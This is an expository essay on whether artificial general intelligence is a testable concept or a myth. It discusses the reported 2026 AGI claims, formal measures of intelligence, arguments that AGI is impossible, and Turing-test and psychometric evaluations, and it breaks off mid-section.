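# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Is a Testable Concept or a Myth

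## What AGI, a testable criterion and a myth are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a single machine that can learn and do most of the mental work that people do. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, which means programs for one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several AI companies name AGI as their goal, and researchers have proposed many definitions and tests for it. Others doubt that the term has a definite meaning. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that people in the field hotly debate what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all", while large companies and governments make decisions based on it.

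Sceptics often conflate two complaints about AGI. One is that it is untestable, meaning that no observation could settle whether a given machine has it. The other is that it is a myth. Either can be true of a concept without the other.

### The arrival claims of September 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and signed off with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". Several reporters put the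 phrase in a headline, including Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

In the reported remarks, neither man tied his statement to a test. In his five-sentence post, as it appears in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Huang writes that training Astra used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that it took four years to get from ChatGPT to Astra. He then announces AGI, congratulates OpenAI, and adds that another 400,000 chips will come online next. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* complained that this was a sales pitch and pointed out that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless. The post was his second declaration of AGI of the year. In the first, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he cited the popularity of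 AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. A commercial motive doesn't make a statement false, but Huang gave readers nothing to check his claim against.

Brockman was more guarded. He left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment (Fortune, 2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold", perhaps with the model before Astra, perhaps with Astra, perhaps with the one after. Taken literally, that is a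 claim about public opinion, which a poll could test without any examination of the model.

OpenAI claimed less than its president did. Its launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted. Brockman posted on launch day that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, but the foundation that runs the benchmark said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

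The people who disagreed with Brockman had a similar problem. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But if there is no stable measure, nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI, and a confident "no" is as unjustified as a confident "yes".

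### Where the term came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in an article about automated arms production and the risks of new technology, but few people noticed. Separately, a group of AI researchers planning a book considered the titles "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" but liked neither. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's mailing list, and the name had stuck by 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud said in an online discussion that he had used the term first, and a search confirmed it. This account comes from Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay whose title asks why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. It is a secondary source that relies partly on Legg's recollections, so the finer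 details may be inaccurate. The book, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, was published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

Legg's circle wanted a word for a goal they thought the rest of the field had given up. In the late 1990s, AI's celebrated achievements were systems like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov and could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Mitchell said that "AGI" was an attempt to get back to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase".

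Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research when the term "AGI" was new, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative." She said it divided the field into people working toward real intelligence and people supposedly wasting their time on smaller things, although several of those smaller things later helped advance machine intelligence. If she is right, "AGI" has referred to a camp of researchers as well as a kind of machine since its first years, so it was not a purely technical term even before marketing departments used it.

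The meaning of AGI has changed since. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that the common definitions of AGI gradually dropped the physical world, until the term meant what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The expected level of ability has shifted too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superhuman intelligence. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. The first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

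On that reading, AGI arrived some years ago, as Agüera y Arcas said in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Joscha Bach, another of the term's early champions, disagrees that today's models qualify, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything a model can do and still differ on whether it is AGI, so measuring the model better would not settle their disagreement.

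### What makes a criterion testable

What might help is an operational criterion, a rule that states what to observe, and what result counts, before a term applies. The best-known example in this field is Alan Turing's. Finding "intelligent" too vague to argue about, Turing proposed in 1950 to call a machine intelligent if people could not tell its conversation from a human being's. (Brockman retold this story with admiration in the Stratechery interview, some way before he described AGI as "almost this blurry thing".)

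A usable criterion of this kind needs something observable, a threshold (the score or level at which the answer becomes "yes"), a reference group (the people with whom the machine is compared) and a judge. It also needs a possible result that everyone would have to accept as "no". Under the "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has AGI when it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The observable is the pot of coffee, the householder can judge, and the reference group is presumably any competent adult visitor. Failure to make the coffee would be a clear "no". The popular version doesn't specify whether one success is enough or whether the machine must succeed in, for example, nine unfamiliar kitchens out of ten, but a threshold would be easy to add.

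OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is partly a testable criterion, because work is observable and "most" is a kind of threshold. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, which could give three different answers. "Humans" could mean average adults or people who do the job for a living, and a machine that drafts a will better than the average adult may be far worse than a professional. The definition also leaves open who decides whether it has been met. Tech Trenches still considers it checkable because it ties AGI to payroll. Johnson objects that "economically valuable" hides a value judgement, since what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. I see no real conflict between these views, because choosing which work to include takes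 a value judgement, but anyone can run the comparison once that list is fixed.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed several levels of AGI, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". The levels provide thresholds, but as Scientific American pointed out, the researchers did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to set the human benchmark.

The claims of September 2026 fall well short of this standard. Huang's statement has none of the parts. Brockman's has a judge, but that judge is each individual reader, so a "no" binds only the reader who reaches it. One of the sceptics, Toby Walsh, came closest to a testable statement. Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He doesn't define "trivial",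 but he names a reference group and an outcome that would prove him wrong.

A criterion can be fully specified and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The written part of a driving test has a pass mark, an examiner and plenty of people who fail, but a candidate can get full marks without ever having driven. It is a good test of knowing the rules of the road but a poor test of driving, which is why examiners also watch candidates drive. The coffee test has the same weakness, because an engineer could build a robot that finds kettles in unfamiliar kitchens and does nothing else, and few people would call that general intelligence.

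A test's validity also depends on who takes it. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, so the exam is a fairly good sign of wider ability in people. Mitchell warns that this inference may fail for a machine, which may be repeating its training data and may lack the abilities that come with the same score in a human. Johnson argues more generally that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. Walsh doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because AGI is supposed to be general.

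"AGI is testable" can be a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that someone can write a checkable rule and call any machine that meets it AGI, which is plainly true. The ambitious claim is that we could conclude from a pass that the machine has general intelligence, and most of the serious disagreement is about this claim.

### Two senses of "myth"

In everyday speech a myth is a false belief, like the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. Someone who calls AGI a myth in this sense needs to say which belief is false: that AGI has arrived, that anyone could ever build it, or that "general intelligence" refers to anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the last of these, which is the strongest position of the three. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", she told Scientific American, because different problems call for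 different abilities, and these can interfere with one another. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons are bad at long-term planning.

In the second sense, which comes from the study of culture, a myth is a widely shared story that organises what people believe and do, whether or not it is true. Vincent Mosco, a Canadian sociologist who applied the idea to computers and the internet in *The Digital Sublime* (2004), described myths as living or dead rather than true or false. A myth lives only as long as people repeat it, make plans by it and find meaning in it, so it may survive being refuted or coming true.

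Gopnik also called AGI "a very good marketing slogan", which fits the second sense because it concerns what the word does for those who use it. Her two remarks would need quite different evidence. Studies of cognition bear on whether general intelligence exists, while evidence that AGI is a living myth would come from speeches, budgets and careers. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. That is the right sort of evidence, but it is a journalist's summary, and investors might have paid for useful software under any name.

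In the false-belief sense, being a myth and being testable are entangled. Observation can refute a belief only if some observation would count against it, so a critic who says that AGI is too vague to test cannot also say that tests have shown it to be false. (The critic can still argue, as Gopnik does, that the idea behind it is mistaken.) In Mosco's sense the two questions come apart completely, and examples from outside AI fill all four combinations:

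| | A living myth in Mosco's sense | Not a myth |
|---|---|---|
| **Testable** | Landing a person on the Moon before 1970 | A phone battery that keeps 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges |
| **Not testable** | Manifest Destiny, the belief that Providence meant the United States to spread across North America | A "user-friendly" printer |

The Moon landing is the most relevant example for AGI. President Kennedy's 1961 goal was highly testable because it had a deadline and an obvious way to fail. It was also a story that influenced budgets, careers and national pride, and it remained one after the landing succeeded. People's devotion to AGI is therefore not evidence that the concept is empty, and a well-made test of AGI would not show that the devotion is reasonable.

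Different uses of "AGI" fall in different rows of the grid. The coffee test belongs in the top row and Huang's post in the bottom row. The column depends on how people treat the word, so it could change even if every definition stayed the same. Row and column may still be causally linked. Vagueness might help keep a story alive, because people can go on believing a prophecy through any number of disappointments if they never agreed on what would count as failure. But the story flourished around Kennedy's deadline even though the deadline was precise.

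## Formal definitions of general intelligence, and proofs that it cannot be built

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to define intelligence with an equation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal definition that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments, then replaces each phrase with a mathematical object. Of the available definitions, this one should be the most likely to avoid the vagueness of claims that AGI has arrived.

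### An equation for intelligence

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is a dollar. Always guessing one is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice after some rounds if they are biased and change the guess. Most tasks fit this format because the designer of an environment can give rewards for anything.

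The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ lies between 0 and 1. $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. $K(\mu)$, the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of program. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the sum ($\sum$) of expected reward times weight over every environment in $E$.

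The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also produces those four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The choice matters a great deal because the weights determine which environments count, and an environment isn't important to anyone just because it takes few bits to describe.

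The equation sensibly gives narrow machines low scores. Deep Blue would earn a very high reward in the environment "chess", which has a small weight, and next to nothing elsewhere. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher overall. But the equation has no threshold, so it can rank agents but can't establish that any of them has general intelligence. It also has no reference group. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. If so, the equation would fit poorly with a definition of AGI as roughly the range of abilities a person has.

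### Why nobody can compute the score

To show that a program's length is $K(\mu)$, we need to show that no shorter program produces the same environment. We could run all the shorter programs, but some run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones will stop. So we can often find a short program and never learn whether it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

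Legg and Hutter accept this, and say they have written a definition, not a test. They compare it with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although any actual check can only look for a finite list of regularities. If we redefined "random" as "passes these checks", somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the strong definition and improve the checks.

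An approximate test could sample environments instead of covering them all, and replace $K$ with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure, devised by Leonid Levin, in his C-Test of the late 1990s. The test consists of letter puzzles with a calculated complexity, such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _", which has complexity 12. (The answer is g, because two series alternate.) According to Legg and Hutter, people who took it got intuitively reasonable results, and in 2007 they knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test. They objected that the test-taker only looks at a finished pattern and never has to act.

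Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe addressed that in 2010 by proposing an "anytime" test. The examiner places the agent in a series of interactive environments, starting with simple, fast ones and adjusting the difficulty to how well the agent does. The examiner can stop at any time and read off an estimate, which should improve the longer the test runs. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) described the original score as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without reaching it. They built a prototype that scores agents on a sample of generated programs.

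These proposals deal with the computability problem fairly well, because a finite sample gives an estimate with some error, as an opinion poll does. But the population being sampled depends on the reference machine.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. This usually matters little, because any universal computer can imitate any other if we first give it a translation program, so switching machines changes every $K$ by at most the length of that program. Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the reference machine was simple. They also conceded that switching machines can change the ranking of agents, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the measure depends on no subjective criteria.

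A toy case with two environments, A and B, shows how a ranking can change. Agent X earns 1 in A and 0 in B, while Agent Y earns 0.2 in A and 1 in B.

| Shortest programs | Weight of A | Weight of B | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K(A)=1$, $K(B)=3$ | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| $K(A)=3$, $K(B)=1$ | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.525 |

X is more than twice as intelligent as Y on one machine, but Y is more than four times as intelligent as X on the other, even though neither agent has changed. Each program length differs by two bits between the machines, a difference theorists would normally ignore.

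In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how severe this problem can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, provided the examiner uses the same reference machine.

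In outline, their proof starts with any behaviour that a computer could carry out, however bad, such as always moving left. It then constructs an environment that runs normally as long as the agent keeps moving left, but gives zero reward forever after a single move to the right, which Leike and Hutter call "going to hell". The reference machine is chosen so that this environment has a very short program and therefore gets nearly all the weight. AIXI will then keep moving left unless its expected reward for doing so is already close to zero, because any other move looks ruinous. Since it never moves right, it never discovers that the real environment has no such penalty.

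AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the examiner uses a different reference machine, and any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Prediction doesn't have the same problem, because a forecaster sees what happens next whatever it guessed and can correct a bad starting assumption, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it tries.

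We would need a rule for picking a natural machine to exclude the perverse ones in a principled way, even if nobody would choose a perverse one in practice. Leike and Hutter call another machine in their paper "unnatural", but they report that no such rule is in sight. The score is like an inflation rate, which depends on which goods the statisticians put in the basket. Inflation is measurable because two people who agree on the basket will get the same rate, but mathematics alone can't determine the right basket. Universal intelligence is likewise testable once someone has chosen the machine.

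### Whether any intelligence is general

Another group of critics objects to the word "general". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way, so a machine that matched it wouldn't be general either. They say evolution made people good at what kept them alive, and people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, using programs that aren't particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it.

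Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it is equally true of every machine anyone could build. If "general" required handling more than that, nothing would be general and the word would be useless for telling systems apart.

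The objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It implies that no method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally. Suppose an agent sees three coin tosses and has to predict the fourth. There are sixteen possible sequences of four tosses, and any given first three tosses are followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. Any rule for predicting the fourth toss is therefore right in exactly eight of the sixteen cases.

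The theorem depends on counting all the records equally. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that it doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. On most reference machines, four heads in a row would get more weight than three heads and a tail, so an agent that expects patterns to continue would do better than one that doesn't.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This argument is separate from the theorem and weaker, because it assumes that every task needs its own share. Someone who learns to count can use that skill in thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves note that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when they compete.

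I think the best reply is that "general" means able to do a broad range of the tasks in our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares Hutter's universal agent with Google's self-driving system. The universal agent starts with no knowledge of Earth, so it would be unsafe to ride in a car it was driving. Google's system would be much safer, but it would do worse than the universal agent in environments unrelated to driving. For most purposes, we want a system between the two, one that can drive and also do many of the other things people do. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because it weights all possible tasks equally, while the tasks of our world share objects, causes and languages.

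François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, has written that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues consider that a contradiction in terms. But the word "general" can be used in a limited sense, as in "general practitioner", a doctor who doesn't do heart surgery.

They also make a practical argument that specialised systems outperform general ones. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, made large gains because its designers concentrated on a single scientific problem. This is a good reason to build specialised systems, but it isn't evidence that a broad system is impossible. A machine that was second best at every mental task would still meet most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match the specialists by routing work to its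 own specialised parts.

The rest of their objection, that somebody has to say which tasks count, also applies to their own proposal. They want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns, which is testable, but they don't define what makes a task useful.

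### Software, body and judge

Michael Timothy Bennett, a researcher at the Australian National University, thinks these definitions measure the wrong object. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) divides any trial of a machine into three functions: the software $f_1$, the hardware $f_2$ that runs it and turns it into behaviour, and the environment $f_3$ in which the behaviour succeeds or fails. The environment includes the person who decides whether the machine has done its job. We observe $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, so changing $f_2$ or $f_3$ can change the result even when the software stays the same. For example, a chess program that wins on a fast computer may lose on time on an old phone. It therefore makes little sense to credit the result to $f_1$ alone.

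Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. Leike and Hutter's theorem is one of his main pieces of evidence, because its reference machine is the interpreter between a program and the world.

He also doubts that simplicity is the right guide to prediction, because how complex something is depends on the body that interprets it. He prefers hypotheses that constrain behaviour as little as possible while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest hypothesis. This result is evidence against treating Occam's razor as the whole of intelligence, but binary arithmetic is a very small domain from which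 to draw conclusions about general intelligence.

His own proposal is to describe software, body and environment together, and to call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This avoids choosing weights but leaves many pairs of systems unranked, such as one that can do only task A and another that can do only task B. His standard for AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist.

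His criticism is a reason to be careful about what we attribute a score to, but not a reason to think AGI is untestable, because we can test whole systems, which are all anyone can test in practice.

### An argument from dialogue

Some critics go further and claim to prove that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue. They add that a computer can run only what somebody can model mathematically, so no program can converse as people do. They hold that AGI requires this ability and conclude that it is impossible. The conclusion follows if the premises are true.

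The premise that AGI requires dialogue is partly a choice about how to define AGI. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by arguing that almost any useful work requires a machine to understand what people say or write. They also think that definitions which ignore human intelligence are too broad. If intelligence meant achieving complex goals in complex environments, a one-millimetre worm that reproduces in a compost heap would count as intelligent.

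Landgrebe and Smith then say that a convincing machine would have to hold spoken conversations of any length, do more than react to prompts, see the person it was talking to, and never require that person to make a special effort. They say that meeting these criteria would be strong evidence of AGI, which seems right. But the criteria would be too strict as necessary conditions, because blind people plainly have general intelligence but can't see who is talking. It is much easier to accept the weaker premise that AGI must be able to handle open-ended language somehow.

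The argument depends mostly on the claim that no mathematical model is possible. Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons. First, conversation violates the assumptions of the known mathematical models, for example that the next step depends only on the present one. Second, it varies so much that there could never be enough training data. Third, people leave much of what they mean unsaid. Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation in which Mary refers to something said four turns earlier. This reminds Jack of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with it in mind, so his answer looks erratic to her.

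But a machine can talk to Mary without predicting what Jack will say, as long as it produces one of the many replies that would make sense to her. Landgrebe and Smith compare an utterance to the decay of a radioactive atom, which nobody can predict from what came before. Yet they say elsewhere in the paper that physicists model radioactive decay very well. Physicists do this by modeling the overall pattern and treating each single decay as random. A program can also use more of the conversation than the last remark. Language models of the time already predicted each word from a stretch of the preceding text.

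Later systems have weakened the argument about data. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith could cite chatbots that gave bland answers and lost track of the conversation, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. A few years later, millions of people were having long, open-ended conversations with ChatGPT. This shows that a system can learn to handle sentences nobody has written before without having seen every combination, though it doesn't show that any machine meets all their criteria.

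The lack of a known model also does not prove that no model is possible. Landgrebe and Smith often write that dialogue is beyond current mathematics, and their conclusion allows for a new type of model that could represent it. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of nature but say that it is too complex to model. This may well be true for a long time, but it describes a difficulty and does not prove impossibility.

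### An argument from intractability

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer who can draw as many samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than it would by chance. They prove that this problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in general within a practical amount of time, however good the data. The proof relies on a standard assumption in computer science about which problems are hard, and few people would dispute that assumption.

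Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can learn efficiently from every possible distribution of situations and behaviours, but human behaviour is only one distribution, and it might be among the easier ones to learn. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the built-in biases that make a learning system better at some patterns than at others.

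His objection seems correct to me. If hardness over all possible data were enough to rule out learning, it would also rule out spam filters, since an adversary could invent a distribution of emails that no filter could learn. The no-free-lunch argument had the same flaw, because it too used a result about all possible worlds to draw a conclusion about ours. The theorem may be sound, but we still lack a reason to think that people are one of the hard cases.

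### What a proof of impossibility takes for granted

Someone who claims to have proved that AGI is impossible cannot also say that the term has no meaning, because a proof requires a definition. Euclid could prove that there is no largest prime number because "largest prime number" has an exact meaning, even though no number fits it. Van Rooij and colleagues likewise had to turn human-like AI into a formal problem before they could prove anything about it.

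A proof that AGI cannot be built doesn't need a complete definition of AGI. "Heap" is a vague word, but no heap of sand contains zero grains, because every reasonable way of making the word precise rules that out. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith need only one condition that every reasonable definition of AGI would share. A critic can also take the definitions one at a time. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the field has no agreed meaning for AGI, then argue that one definition is infeasible, another inconsistent and another impossible to assess. Their position is coherent because each objection applies to a specific definition.

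Landgrebe and Smith define AGI clearly enough for it to be fairly testable. By their own account, a machine that met their criteria for conversation would be strong evidence that they were wrong.

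## Tests that compare machines with human abilities

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed using conversation to test whether a machine can think, as Landgrebe and Smith later did. His version is short and cheap enough that researchers have tried it on hundreds of people.

### The imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, an interrogator types messages to two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, then says which is the person. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes Turing's view that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The interrogator can ask for a poem, a sum or an opinion about the weather, so preparing a machine for one subject isn't enough.

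Turing set no exact pass mark. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), later writers often say that a machine passes if no more than about two-thirds of judges identify it correctly. This figure probably comes from Turing's forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. But he was predicting progress, not setting a standard for intelligence. The other obvious pass mark is 50%, the accuracy judges would get by guessing.

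Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a simpler version of the test in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches keywords, and only 67% for real people. GPT-4 therefore passed if the threshold was 50%, but not if it had to match the score of real people.

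*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) then used the full game with two witnesses. Jones and Bergen first reported results in 2025, and the peer-reviewed paper appeared in May 2026. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reused the transcripts, describes the set-up. The 284 participants played eight rounds each, as interrogators or as human witnesses. In each five-minute round, the interrogator saw both conversations side by side. Some models had a persona prompt, an extra instruction to behave like an introverted, nerdy college student who is into internet culture.

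Three systems reached at least 50% with a suitable prompt. GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, had the highest rate, with interrogators picking it as the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would score about 50%, so the interrogators could tell the two witnesses apart fairly reliably but mistook the model for the human. GPT-4.5 seems to have matched their idea of a person better than the real people did.

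In the 557 pairs of conversations that Hager and colleagues kept, human judges mistook the machine for the person about 31% of the time without the persona prompt and 60% of the time with it. This comparison may exaggerate the prompt's effect somewhat, because ELIZA and the older GPT-4o were only tested without it. The prompt, a paragraph about being shy and nerdy, can't have made a model better at reasoning, so a result that depends on it is poor evidence of general intelligence.

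Jones and Bergen say their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence. In their 2024 study, judges relied more on style and on social and emotional cues than on intelligence in the traditional sense. ELIZA, a keyword program, convinced judges in a fifth of short conversations, so fooling people for five minutes takes much less than general intelligence. That is a good reason to be unimpressed by the result, though anyone who dismisses it risks being accused of moving the threshold after a machine has met it. IEEE Spectrum also points out that top language models were still making mistakes that few people would, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry".

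The result depends on the judge as well. On the same transcripts, GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, identified the human conversation 89% of the time, compared with 78% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for the human judges. Both programs are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on such models' writing, so they might do worse against current systems. The two programs also have different weaknesses. When the machine was ELIZA, GPTZero was right only 59% of the time, while Claude was right every time. Calling a machine "indistinguishable from a person" is therefore a claim about both the machine and the judge.

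*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that machines have recently passed only "a very simple version" of the test. Longer conversations and expert interrogators would make it harder. But a harder version would still penalise a machine for being too capable, since judges could identify one that multiplied two ten-digit numbers in a second. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, extended the idea to six tasks, including word association, image captioning and colour estimation. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and several AI judges. These tasks cover a much wider range of abilities than conversation alone, but the tests still measure resemblance to people, and a machine could have every human ability without resembling people.

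### A battery borrowed from psychology

In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) argued for abandoning single pass-or-fail tests. A single task can't show that a machine would adapt to others, a pass doesn't show how good the machine is, and the result often depends on somebody's opinion. He preferred the approach of psychologists, who test people on a battery of different tasks and report a number.

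*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of large language models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

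"A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to make its definition measurable. The theory grew out of a century of research in which psychologists gave many people a range of ability tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, which suggests that both tasks draw on one underlying ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with a few broad ones above many narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow it to some extent.

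Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities and give each one 10 points. A score of 100 counts as AGI.

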